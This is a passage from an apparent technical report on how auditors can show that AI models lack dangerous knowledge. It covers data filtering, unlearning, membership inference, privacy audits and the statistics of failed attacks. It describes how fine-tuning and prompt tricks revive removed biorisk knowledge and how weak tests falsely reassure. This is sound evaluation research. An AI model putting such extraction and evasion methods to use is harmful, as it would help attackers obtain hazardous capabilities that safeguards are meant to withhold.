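In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) varied how closely the fine-tuning viruses were related to the test viruses. When they held back one species and fine-tuned Evo 2 on others from its genus, the model soon predicted the missing species as well as it predicted harmless DNA. When they held back a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family, perplexity fell by about 20% in one case and hardly at all in another. Close relatives share much of their genetic sequence,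 so an auditor should expect the first result if the fine-tuning data largely supplied the answer.

Wei's team also reported signs of hidden knowledge in Evo 2. Without any fine-tuning, a probe could predict from the model's activations how mutations would affect a virus. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.159 with laboratory results, about as high as those of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not removed such viruses from its training data. For Evo 2's ordinary output, the correlation was only 0.034. Wei's team took this to mean that the filter had not kept the knowledge out.

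Wei and colleagues' own baseline weakens that conclusion. The same kind of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a text model not trained on DNA sequences, reached a correlation of about 0.10, so roughly two-thirds of the score may reflect what the probe learned from its training examples. The rest probably comes from patterns that viral genes share with the genes Evo 2 did see. That would be inference from permitted data rather than memory of excluded genomes, though it still matters for safety. Wei and colleagues also describe all these correlations as modest and say the model is not readily exploitable for harm.

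Nobody has an unfiltered copy of Evo 2, so these studies could not measure how much its filter achieved. Maiwald and colleagues measured the effect of filtering by training pairs of protein models, one with viral proteins in its training data and one without, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. In the largest pair, filtering lowered the correlation for viral mutations by 0.124 and barely changed it for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80. The filtered models had not been trained on these proteins before, so they clearly learned the knowledge from fine-tuning.

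Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not durable, while O'Brien and colleagues call it resistant to tampering, but their results are closer than those conclusions suggest. The protein models needed up to about 1.4 billion tokens to recover, several times what O'Brien's team used, and the computing costs were similar. The supply of data differs, because most viral sequences are in public databases, whereas an attacker would have to collect hazardous documents. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* accordingly describes filtering of biological models as slowing or deterring attackers without stopping them.

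### Filtering by AI companies

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained language models of the same size with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on harmless tests. The post describes this as a 33% reduction because the model's lead over the 25% expected from guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The remaining two-thirds of that lead could have come from documents that the filter missed or from general science, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The team did not test fine-tuning.

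The experiment also shows how hard it is to check a filter. The team had no labelled examples, so they used language models to write harmful and harmless documents and tested six kinds of classifier on them. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, which scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means no missed documents and no false alarms. But when they added it as a further filtering step on real training text, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. The artificial documents were probably too unlike real ones.

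Companies that release open models usually publish much less than this. OpenAI wrote in its documentation for gpt-oss that it filtered the training data for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity (quoted in Fortune, 2025). To judge the filter, an outsider would also need to know what it screened for, how much it removed and how an unfiltered version of the model would have scored on hazardous questions.

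Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, complained to Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. She attributed this to competition and worries about copyright. O'Brien's team released their code and their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could test them.

A developer may truthfully say that it filtered training data for safety even if the filtering had little to do with weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that its developers filtered the training data "to reduce safety risks". The steps it describes remove duplicates, personal data, and sexual content or other material unsuitable for work. It defers filters aimed at individual harms until future training.

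### What a filter misses

If 100,000 documents mention the Varnholt bell and a filter catches 99% of them, the remaining 1,000 are still more than enough for the model to learn the name. If each of the 100,000 documents contained a different fact, the same filter would keep out 99% of the facts. The error rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of what the model will learn.

If a fact appears in k documents, and the filter misses each one independently with a probability of 1%, the chance that at least one gets through is

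1 − 0.99^k.

That chance is 1% for a fact in one document, 63% for a fact in 100 documents, and over 99% for a fact in 500. Real misses are not independent, which can make matters worse. For example, an English keyword filter could miss every document about the bell in another language, including the only ones that describe it in detail.

A stricter filter misses fewer hazardous documents but discards more useful text. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Because hazardous passages also appear in otherwise harmless documents, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead of keeping or deleting whole documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists cost, filtering errors and damage to data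 quality as the main difficulties, and adds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

Shilov's team trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. When even a few Spanish stories slipped through, the model quickly got better at predicting Spanish. The team warns that larger models learn more from each example, so a leak that is harmless in a small model may matter in a large one.

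An auditor will struggle to find such leaks by reading documents at random. If 1,000 hazardous documents remain among 500 million, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 2% chance of containing one. The auditor would have to read about 1.5 million documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A better check is to search the unfiltered collection by a different method, such as following citations from known hazardous papers. If this search finds 500 hazardous documents and the filter had removed 490 of them, the filter probably catches about 98% of hazardous documents. That estimate will be too high if both methods miss the same kinds of document, such as scanned pages that neither can read.

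### Confining the knowledge to removable parts

Some researchers try to limit the harm from missed documents by controlling where a model stores what it learns. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small part of the network for the target subject. Text labelled as biology could change only the weights in that part, which they set to zero after training. Unlabelled biology articles could change any of the weights. But in the experiments with Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved part, which had already begun to specialise. Deleting that part therefore also removed some of what the model had learned from the unlabelled text.

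Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a version with several removable modules. They trained models with 800 million weights on general text and code, and on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Each of those four subjects had its own module. A company could then leave the virology module in place for a vetted laboratory and remove it for everyone else.

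The researchers compared each model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 0.85 on a subject means the model predicts text on it as well as the ordinary model did 85% of the way through training. When every document was correctly labelled, removing modules worked about as well as filtering. When only half the data was labelled, the filtered models still scored 0.85 on the subjects they were meant to lack, while the models with their modules removed scored 0.60. The researchers removed the labels at random, and they say it is still unknown what happens when labelling errors follow a pattern, as they probably would in practice.

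The developer of a filtered model can use training records to show that the hazardous text was left out, but with this approach the records would count against a claim of absence. In Roland's main experiment, the model trained on all of the hazardous text, and about half of the hazardous batches also updated the weights shared by every subject. The developer would therefore have to rely on tests of the model after removing the module. An auditor would have an unusually good positive control for those tests, because reattaching the module shows whether a test can detect the knowledge when it is present. According to Roland and colleagues, Anthropic has not applied the technique to its production models.

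### Other ways in

A modern model learns from more than the filtered web text. Developers then fine-tune it on conversations, worked problems and specialist documents, and a single technical collection added at this stage could restore what the filter removed. O'Brien's team filtered both phases of their training but did not train their models to follow instructions, so they had no later stage of that kind to check.

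A model can also acquire knowledge through distillation, in which a developer trains it on the outputs or predictions of another model, called the teacher. Beam's developers, for example, used distillation to combine the abilities of two teachers, one of them trained specifically for safety. If a teacher has learned the name of the Varnholt bell, the new model may learn it from the teacher's answer about clock towers, even if no documents about the bell are in the new model's training data. An auditor therefore also needs records for the teachers, or has to search all the text they generated for the new model.

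A teacher model that does not use its knowledge may pass on much less of it. Rathi and Radford describe earlier research in which a new model learned from one that had undergone unlearning, and performed like a model trained only on harmless data. The teacher may still have held the knowledge in its weights, but the new model could learn only from the teacher's outputs.

### Inferring what the filter removed

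A filter can remove every document that states a fact and still leave enough for a model to work it out. If the two clues about the founder's daughter were in separate training documents, a filter that searched for the Varnholt bell's name would keep both. A model that combined them would be doing reconstruction in the strict sense, except that the clues are in the training data and the model does the combining.

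Barez and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities could return in this way, but they do not measure how often this happens. Language models have recovered unlearned information in this way when the supporting facts were left in place, but filtering experiments have had more mixed results.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models on some virus families but not others. The models performed worse mainly on the missing families, so training on the other families did not readily make up for the omission. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. Some of that gain probably came from training on the task itself. After the same fine-tuning, the unfiltered model was still 0.091 ahead, so the permitted data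 replaced only part of what the filter removed.

Larger models may be better at inferring the knowledge that filtering removed. Roland and colleagues found that, between 50 million and 5 billion weights, larger filtered models did better on the removed subject than smaller ones, though they fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size. Maiwald's team saw a similar widening gap in proteins. Someone planning an attack cares how much help a model gives, not how much more an unfiltered version would have given. All these models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which are much better at putting clues together.

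When a model produces a fact that seems to be missing from its training data, it may not have inferred it. Rathi and Radford note that researchers saw such cases in early language models, and a search can easily miss a sentence buried in an unrelated document. To test for inference directly, an auditor could plant clues to an invented fact in the training text, leave out the fact itself, and ask the trained model for it. The result would show how well a model of that size can combine scattered clues, though hazardous science may be harder or easier to piece together than the invented fact.

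### Combining records with attacks, and the problem of search

When an attack fails, the main worry is that the model has the knowledge but the attack did not reach it. A checked data record makes this less likely by giving evidence that the model never learned it. Attacks, in turn, can expose knowledge that came from a document the filter missed, a careless round of fine-tuning or the model's own inference. The two kinds of evidence fail for different reasons, so together they are stronger than two failed attacks of the same type. However, the record has to cover every stage of training, and the auditor needs some assurance that it belongs to the model under test.

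A model can use what it reads in a prompt as well as what is in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on hazardous biology. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. Models trained on filtered data did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using it, but none of the defences the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

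These small models answered questions about a passage that someone had already found for them. A capable model with a search tool can find the passage itself, compare it with others and fill in missing steps. Blocking hazardous pages would help, but the model could still combine facts from pages that look harmless. A company that controls its model's search tool can at least monitor what the model looks up and writes. Anyone who downloads an open model can connect it to whatever tools and documents they like. No one can tell from the training records, or from a failed attack on the model alone, what it will do with them.

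## How much a failed attack proves

Good training records are evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, but an auditor will usually want to attack the model as well. If every attack fails, the auditor has to decide how strongly this suggests that the model lacks the knowledge. Part of that is arithmetic, but the harder part is judging whether the attacks would have worked on a model that had the knowledge.

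### What zero successes rule out

Suppose an auditor asks a model 300 times for the name of the Varnholt bell, and it never answers Odile. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The auditor finds the value of p that would make this happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 failures, p is about 1%. If the true success rate were any higher, the auditor would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper limit. The true rate may be far lower, or zero.

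A 1% success rate is enough for an attacker who keeps trying. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that an attack with this rate has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts, and a 98% chance in 400. The table shows what different numbers of failures imply about an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper limit on success per attempt | Attacker's chance over 1,000 attempts, at that limit |
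|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

To show that an attacker has at most a 1% chance of success, the auditor needs about 300 times as many failed attempts as the attacker will make. An auditor with the weights can sometimes avoid making so many attempts by directly calculating the probability that the model gives a particular answer, as in the tests for memorised text.

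The formula also requires independent attempts. An auditor might reach 300 attempts by asking 10 questions 30 times each. If the model gives much the same reply to a question every time, the auditor has in effect made only 10 attempts. Under the exact formula, the model could then know the answers to as many as 26% of such questions.

A program usually marks the replies, and it makes mistakes. If it recognises only half of the correct answers, 300 recorded failures are still consistent with a success rate of 2%. It can also mark failures as successes. If it does this for one failure in 1,000, it has about a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success in 1,000 failures, so a person should check any success that matters. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* adds that a marking program may make different mistakes on different attacks, which can make the weaker attack look stronger.

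Above all, the upper limit applies only to the attack and the kind of questions that the auditor tried. Jang and colleagues extracted much more from their ELM model when they added irrelevant Hindi text to the prompts. Thousands more attempts in English would have lowered the limit for English prompts but not for prompts with Hindi text.

### Checking that the test can find what is there

Three hundred failed attacks look the same whether the model lacks the knowledge or the test can't detect it. An auditor can tell these cases apart with a positive control, which means running the same test on a model known to have hidden knowledge.

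To check whether the test can find hidden knowledge, the developer could plant 100 harmless invented facts in the training text. For this control to work, the facts must remain in the model but be hard to extract, as in Deeb and Roger's model with the frozen layers. The developer could also hide the facts with a change that it knows how to reverse, then reverse it after the test to confirm that they were there. If the developer instead treats the facts in the same way as the dangerous material, the treatment may remove them. The test should then find nothing, and the auditor won't learn whether it can find hidden facts.

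The share of hidden facts that the test finds is called its power. Suppose it finds 60 of the 100. The auditor then uses the same test to look for five dangerous facts and finds none of them. If the model had all five, and the test had an independent 60% chance of finding each one, the chance of missing them all would be

0.4^5 ≈ 0.01, or about 1%.

This is good evidence that the model does not have all five facts, but much weaker evidence that it lacks any particular one. If the model has kept a single fact, the test will miss it 40% of the time, and one fact may be all an attacker needs. The 60% is also an estimate from 100 planted facts. The true power could plausibly be 50%, which would raise the 1% to about 3%.

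The calculation fails if planted facts are easier to find than real ones. If the test has only a 20% chance of finding each dangerous fact, it has a 33% chance of missing all five. Because a model may store facts from a short round of fine-tuning differently, the developer should plant the invented facts at the same stage of training as the dangerous ones, in a similar number of documents and with similarly varied wording.

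It also fails if the target facts are not independent. All five might concern the same pathogen, and the developer might have suppressed the whole subject with a single change to the weights. If an attack can only undo that change completely or not at all, it will find all five facts or none. The chance of missing everything is then 40%, and testing 50 facts about the same pathogen would not reduce it. The auditor would do better to try a second attack that works differently.

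### Membership inference

The best-documented cases of falsely reassuring weak tests come from membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Dwork and colleagues call it tracing and describe it as a much more modest goal for an attacker than reconstruction. It can also test unlearning, because an attacker should be unable to tell a properly unlearned model from one that was never trained on the record.

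The simplest attacks measure how well a model predicts each record. Models tend to predict their training data a little better than other data, so the attacker sets one threshold and guesses that every record above it was in the training data.

A single threshold works badly because some records are easier to predict than others. Suppose a dull sentence about Varnholt scores 85 out of 100 on models that never saw it and 90 on models that did, while an odd inscription on the bell scores 20 and 40. With a threshold of 60 for both, the attacker always guesses that the sentence was in the training data and the inscription was not. If each was in the data half the time, the attacker is right only half the time. With a threshold of 87 for the sentence and 30 for the inscription, the attacker is right every time.

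Stronger attacks set a separate rule for each record. The attacker trains many models, some with the record and some without, and measures how well each group predicts it. The attacker then checks which group the target model resembles. A well-known version is the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapted LiRA to test unlearning. They trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. From each classifier they made 40 models, each of which unlearned a different random selection of 200 pictures, for a total of 10,240 models. They used half of these models to set the attack's rule for each picture and the other half as targets. The attacker had to distinguish pictures that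 a model had unlearned from similar pictures it had never seen, a task where guessing is right 50% of the time.

Before unlearning, the weak attack and the per-example attack were both right more than 78% of the time. Against the two best unlearning methods, the weak attack fell below 55%, which suggested that unlearning had worked. But the per-example attack beat the 50% expected from guessing by two to three times as much. If the weak attack scored 54%, for example, the per-example attack would score between 58% and 62%. The weak attack was also the best of several used in earlier studies, so those studies had probably overstated how well unlearning worked. But the unlearning methods ranked in much the same order under both attacks, so the weak attack may still help a developer choose between methods.

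Every unlearning method tested made some of the pictures in the forget set easier to identify than before. One method did the same to nearly 70% of the pictures the model was supposed to keep.

The team repeated the comparison on PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 300 invented examples, which included random strings, made-up private details such as a woman's salary, and false answers such as the claim that the moon is made of cheddar and cardboard. As a simple positive control, they confirmed before unlearning that the model could reproduce every example, so there was something to remove. After unlearning, the per-example attack was still right at least 80% of the time on the private details and the false answers. The weak attack did far worse, so a tester who relied on it might have concluded that the examples were gone.

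Unlearning can also go too far. With the random strings, the attack was least accurate after two rounds of unlearning and then recovered, because further rounds made the strings so improbable that they stood out. They became less probable than they would be for a model that had never seen them.

### What an average hides

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, describe an extreme case in which a system outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in its training data and 0 if it is not. The system exposes that person completely and nobody else. A tester who tries to identify which of 50,000 people are in the training data will succeed with that one person and do no better than chance on the rest, so the average will suggest near-perfect privacy. Testing more people will make the system look even safer, although that person is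 just as exposed.

Real models have a milder form of the same problem. Researchers often fix the share of non-training records that an attack wrongly flags (the false-positive rate) and report the share of training records that it correctly identifies (the true-positive rate). Aerni's team fixed the false-positive rate at 0.1%, and LiRA identified 4% of the training pictures across all of CIFAR-10. The team then used 20,000 models to measure the attack on each picture separately, and the true-positive rate for the most exposed picture was 99.9%. The most exposed pictures tended to be odd, such as a ship on land or a person labelled "truck".

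Few auditors could train 20,000 models, so the team looked for a way to estimate the worst case with fewer. They used canaries, which are records that a tester plants in the training data to see whether an attack can detect them. With 500 canaries and 64 models, the team came close to the result for the most exposed picture.

The choice of canaries mattered. Pictures picked at random would have given about 4% again, and even the 500 most exposed real pictures gave only 63%. Pictures with random wrong labels worked well, because a model can learn a wrong label only by memorising it. The canaries also had to be independent. If a tester plants 500 photographs of ships on land, the model will learn that ships can be on land, and no single photograph will stand out.

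### Attacks that fit the defence

Aerni's team used this approach to re-examine five methods that other researchers had proposed or used to protect training data. The team used suitable canaries, and new attacks where needed, and found true-positive rates between 2 and more than 50 times as high as in a standard test.

One defence, HAMP, randomises the confidence scores attached to a model's answers but keeps the answers ranked in the same order. LiRA relies on those scores, so it identified only 2.1% of the training pictures. The team then ignored the scores and checked whether the model still labelled a picture correctly after they had shifted it slightly or mirrored it. This nearly tripled the identification rate, even before they used canaries.

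Another defence, SELENA, trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to imitate them. For each picture, the final model imitates only the models that weren't trained on that picture. This seems to fully protect a picture that has no near-duplicate in the data. If there is a near-duplicate, the final model can learn about the picture from models that were trained on it, because it imitates them on the duplicate. The true-positive rate for mislabelled canaries was 13.8% when they had no duplicate and 52.7% when they might have one. The old festival programme that named the Varnholt bell caused a similar leak.

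A third defence trains the final model only on artificial pictures. It looked the most private of the five on average, but it was the second worst for canaries, with a rate of 72.2%.

The team also trained models with so little differential-privacy noise that ε was above 100 million, which guarantees no meaningful privacy. These models still leaked far less under the team's attacks than any of the five defences with similar accuracy. An auditor cannot conclude that a system leaks badly just because its privacy guarantee is useless, or that it leaks little just because a standard attack failed.

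Anyone auditing a language model needs to know how the developer removed the knowledge. In Łucki's tests, removing one direction from the activations revived far more knowledge in the model unlearned with RMU than in the one unlearned with NPO. Hayes and colleagues warn that even their per-example attack may not be the best for every method, because it assumes that a model's scores are normally distributed, and an unlearning method could change that distribution.

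### Auditing a privacy guarantee

Canaries can also test a claim of differential privacy. The guarantee covers every possible result, including an attacker's guess that a record was in the data. If δ is small enough to ignore, the true-positive rate can therefore be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, which means that

ε ≥ ln(true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate).

Suppose an attack on one canary has a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% over many training runs. If these rates are exact, their ratio is 50, so ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9. That would refute a developer's claim that ε is 1.

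In practice, the auditor has to estimate both rates. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and the attack flags 50 of the first group and one of the second. With only one false alarm, the false-positive rate could be as high as 0.56% at 95% confidence, and the true-positive rate could be as low as 3.7%. The auditor can claim only that ε is at least 1.9. If the attack flagged none of the second group, the formula would give an infinite ε, so the auditor would again need an upper limit such as 3/n.

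Training thousands of models for one audit is rarely affordable. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to manage with a single model by planting many canaries at once. The auditor tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model, and then guesses which canaries it saw. The auditor may skip the doubtful ones. If the training method satisfies differential privacy, each guess is right with a probability of at most

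e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1),

which is 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. Suppose the auditor gets 90 guesses out of 100 right. At 95% confidence, the true rate is at least about 84%, which puts ε at 1.6 or more.

On CIFAR-10, Steinke and colleagues found that ε was at least 1.8 for a training method with a proof that ε was at most 4. The true value therefore lies between 1.8 and 4, with 95% confidence. For a method with no proof, the same audit would have given no upper limit. It could refute a claim that ε is at most 1, but it could not establish that ε is at most 4, because a better attack might show that it is at least 10.

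Later work has mostly tried to raise the lower limit. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) adjusts the canary images pixel by pixel so that they reveal more. It notes that auditing a single training run can give looser limits than auditing repeated runs, but is far more practical for large models. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) finds that an audit's quality depends heavily on the canaries, and chooses them by estimating each record's influence on the model. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gets tighter limits by using the attack's scores directly instead of first turning them into yes-or-no guesses. If a better audit raises the lower limit for the same training method, the earlier audit missed part of the leak.

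### Auditing a finished language model

An outside auditor usually can't plant records in the training data because the model has already been trained. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) instead uses records that the auditor knows were in the training data and others that were not.

The main danger is a false positive. Suppose the first group is books from before 2020 and the second is books from after 2023. A program could sort them by vocabulary and topic without using the model, so an attack that sorts them correctly may have gotten no information from the model. Cebere and colleagues estimate how much each record's features reveal about its group, then correct the audit for this. They still detected some leakage from a small GPT-2 model after the correction. The method needs the two groups to overlap, and it can miss a real leak when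 they are very different.

Earlier studies of membership inference on large language models often compared documents from before the end of a model's training with documents from after it. They reported scores of about 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In fairer comparisons, the same attacks often barely beat guessing. Nobody knew whether language models were hard to attack or the attacks were weak, because a proper per-example attack requires training many reference models.

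Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested the LiRA attack by training more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and a billion weights. The largest training sets had 50 million web documents. LiRA clearly beat guessing, so attacks that used less compute had missed a real signal. But its AUC, a score on which guessing gets 0.5, never reached 0.7 on models trained in the usual way, with one pass through a suitable amount of data. On the billion-weight model it was only 0.553. Training a smaller model on the same documents ten times raised LiRA's score on that model to 0.797.

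The study also compared membership inference with extraction. Of the 1,000 documents that the membership attack ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. Yet the team could not realistically extract any of them, since even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A successful membership attack therefore shows that a document left a trace in the model, but not that anyone can extract its contents. A failed attack doesn't prove that the model lacks a fact in the document, because the model may have learned it from other documents.

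Longer documents tended to be easier to identify, as did documents from late in training. The effect of timing is another reason for a developer to plant invented facts early, because a test that finds facts from the last round of fine-tuning may miss dangerous material the model learned much earlier.

### How success grows with effort

An attack that fails in a few attempts may succeed with more, and its average success rate is not enough to predict when. Suppose an attack works in 1% of attempts on a 100-question test. If it has a 1% chance on every question, 400 attempts at each will get answers to about 98 of them. If it always works on one question and never on the other 99, the same number of attempts will get only one answer.

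In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate how the chance of success varies between questions. They try each question a modest number of times, count the successes, and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The fit gives a number α, which is smaller when many questions have a very low chance of success. The share of questions with no success after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α).

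For example, suppose 100 attempts per question succeed on 40% of the questions, and α is 0.4. With 1,000 attempts, the share that resists falls from 60% to

60% × (100 ÷ 1,000)^0.4 ≈ 24%,

so the attack succeeds on about 76%. When the team used 100 attempts to forecast the results of 1,000, their forecasts were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a simpler method.

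Allowing more attempts can also change which attack looks best. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that made small random changes to the prompt did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. An auditor who compared them on single attempts would have chosen the weaker one for a fifteen-attempt test.

This method assumes that attempts are independent and that future questions resemble the tested ones. It is also poorly suited to showing that a model lacks knowledge. Under a beta distribution, every question has some chance of success, so the formula predicts that enough attempts will succeed on all of them, but a model that lacks a fact can give it only by a lucky guess. And if the attack has never succeeded, the auditor has nothing to fit the curve to.

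An auditor who can calculate the probability of a harmful answer can make a forecast even when every attempt has failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated how likely each prompt in a set was to produce a particular harmful answer, then extended the trend in the ten highest probabilities to much larger sets. They assumed that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by the same proportion, a pattern that statisticians often find in extreme values.

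Suppose the best of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of working (10^−6), and the best of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the best of 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the best of 100,000 about 1.7%. An auditor who tried the first 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have seen only failures.

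The team tested the method on several Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, and 72% of the time across a wider range of tests. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

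Ten values are not much data for a forecast, and an unusual set of prompts can make it inaccurate. Most of these tests also measured the probability of one exact answer, while a model might give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test that looked for a key word anywhere in the reply. They forecast whether the best prompt would work more than half the time, and 75% of those forecasts were correct.

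*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the chance of a rare event by splitting it into stages. If one input in 100 gets partway to a harmful answer, one in 100 of those gets further, and one in 100 of those gets all the way, the overall chance is one in a million. The auditor can estimate each stage's probability from far fewer than a million samples, though errors at each stage multiply.

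A language model gives some probability to every possible answer, including ones it never learned, so a forecast above zero does not show that the model has the knowledge. The auditor should make the same forecast for a reference model and check whether the two forecasts differ.

These forecasts also assume that attackers keep drawing from the same supply of prompts. A real attacker may study each failure and change approach, or later read about a new technique. Jones and colleagues suggest combining their forecasts with a deliberate search for the worst prompt. Such a search can get stuck or cover the wrong prompts, but it does not depend on future prompts resembling past ones.

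The number of attempts only partly measures the effort behind an attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that an attack may also use other models to write prompts, a scoring program to choose between them, and calculations on the target's weights. "No success in 400 attempts" could describe a person typing 400 questions or a program that used the weights to improve each prompt before sending it. The program's failure is much better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, so an auditor should report everything the attack used.

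## Standards of proof for a claim of absence

Failed attacks can show that a model probably lacks some piece of dangerous knowledge, but they always leave some doubt, and somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. Privacy regulators and statistical agencies have made this decision about personal data for years. More recently, courts have had to rule on whether AI models contain particular works, and AI companies have had to judge whether their evidence about weapons knowledge is strong enough to justify releasing a model.

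### The motivated intruder

UK data protection law does not cover anonymous information, so the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the national regulator, expects an organisation that calls its data anonymous to justify the label. The organisation has to imagine a "motivated intruder" who wants to identify someone in the data. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes this person as reasonably competent, with access to the internet, libraries and public records, and willing to question people who know the target or advertise for information. The data counts as anonymous if the chance of identification is "sufficiently remote".

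When the ICO recommended the test in 2012, it assumed an intruder with no specialist hacking skills or equipment. It now tells organisations to consider stronger intruders, including criminals, when the data is valuable. It also lists AI chatbots among the tools an intruder might use. The guidance is under review because of a law passed in 2025.

The ICO does not treat a lucky guess as a disclosure, because the intruder needs some certainty that the information is about one person and not another. It also asks for a very robust approach when an organisation publishes data to everyone, because the data is almost impossible to take back.

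A claim of absence is hard to test unless the AI auditor specifies the attacker, which could include the attacker's skill, money, time and access to the weights. A model might withstand a curious student who can only send prompts but not a funded group that can fine-tune a downloaded copy.

### Real intruders and the UK census

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) tried the idea with real people before it published detailed tables from the 2011 census of England and Wales. For *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census*, Tudor, Cornish and Spicer (2013) recruited 18 people to act as intruders. The data was still secret, so all 18 had to be ONS staff or contractors with security clearance.

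Each intruder spent about three and a half hours with 89 tables covering an area of their choice, which could have as few as 40 households. The intruders had a second laptop for searching the internet and up to £50 to spend on websites that sell personal details. They wrote down the name and address of anyone they thought they had found, and how confident they were. The team then checked each claim against the original census form.

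The ONS had protected the tables by swapping, as the US Census Bureau did in 2010, so a count of one might refer to somebody who lived elsewhere. The ONS's standard was "sufficient uncertainty" about whether such counts were real. Tudor and colleagues took this to mean, at a minimum, that most claims should be wrong.

The intruders made more than 50 claims, and about 45% were correct. The table shows the results by the intruders' confidence, highest first.

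| How sure the intruder was | Claims that proved right |
|---|---|
| 80–100% | 47% |
| 60–79% | 67% |
| 40–59% | 38% |
| 20–39% | 11% |
| 0–19% | none |

Claims about the intruders or their families were right 61% of the time, compared with 36% for claims about neighbours. Only one claim linked a stranger found online to the tables, and it was wrong. The intruders rarely learned anything new about a person they had identified. Tudor and colleagues concluded that the protection was adequate and that identifying someone without personal knowledge of them was virtually impossible.

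The result is weaker than that suggests. If there were exactly 50 independent claims, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 59%, so the test could not establish that most claims would be wrong. Two-thirds of the claims made with 60–79% confidence were right.

The test also covered only one kind of attacker. The team left out many similar tables, which reduced the chance of learning something by comparing them, and nobody ran a reconstruction program like the US Census Bureau's. The test is therefore reasonable evidence about nosy neighbours, but little evidence about an attacker who combines thousands of tables by computer. For the 2021 census, the ONS kept the standard of sufficient uncertainty but also made small random changes to the counts, partly to stop people linking tables to reconstruct records.

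Agencies still use intruder tests. The Government Analysis Function, which issues guidance to UK government statisticians, says agencies often use these tests to examine freedom of information requests for specific figures.

### "Very small" risk in US health data

The US health privacy rule, HIPAA, gives hospitals and insurers two ways to show that patient data no longer identifies anyone. They can remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, such as names and phone numbers, if they know of no way to identify someone from what is left. Or they can have a statistical expert determine that the risk of identification is "very small". The expert must consider whether an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or with other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results.

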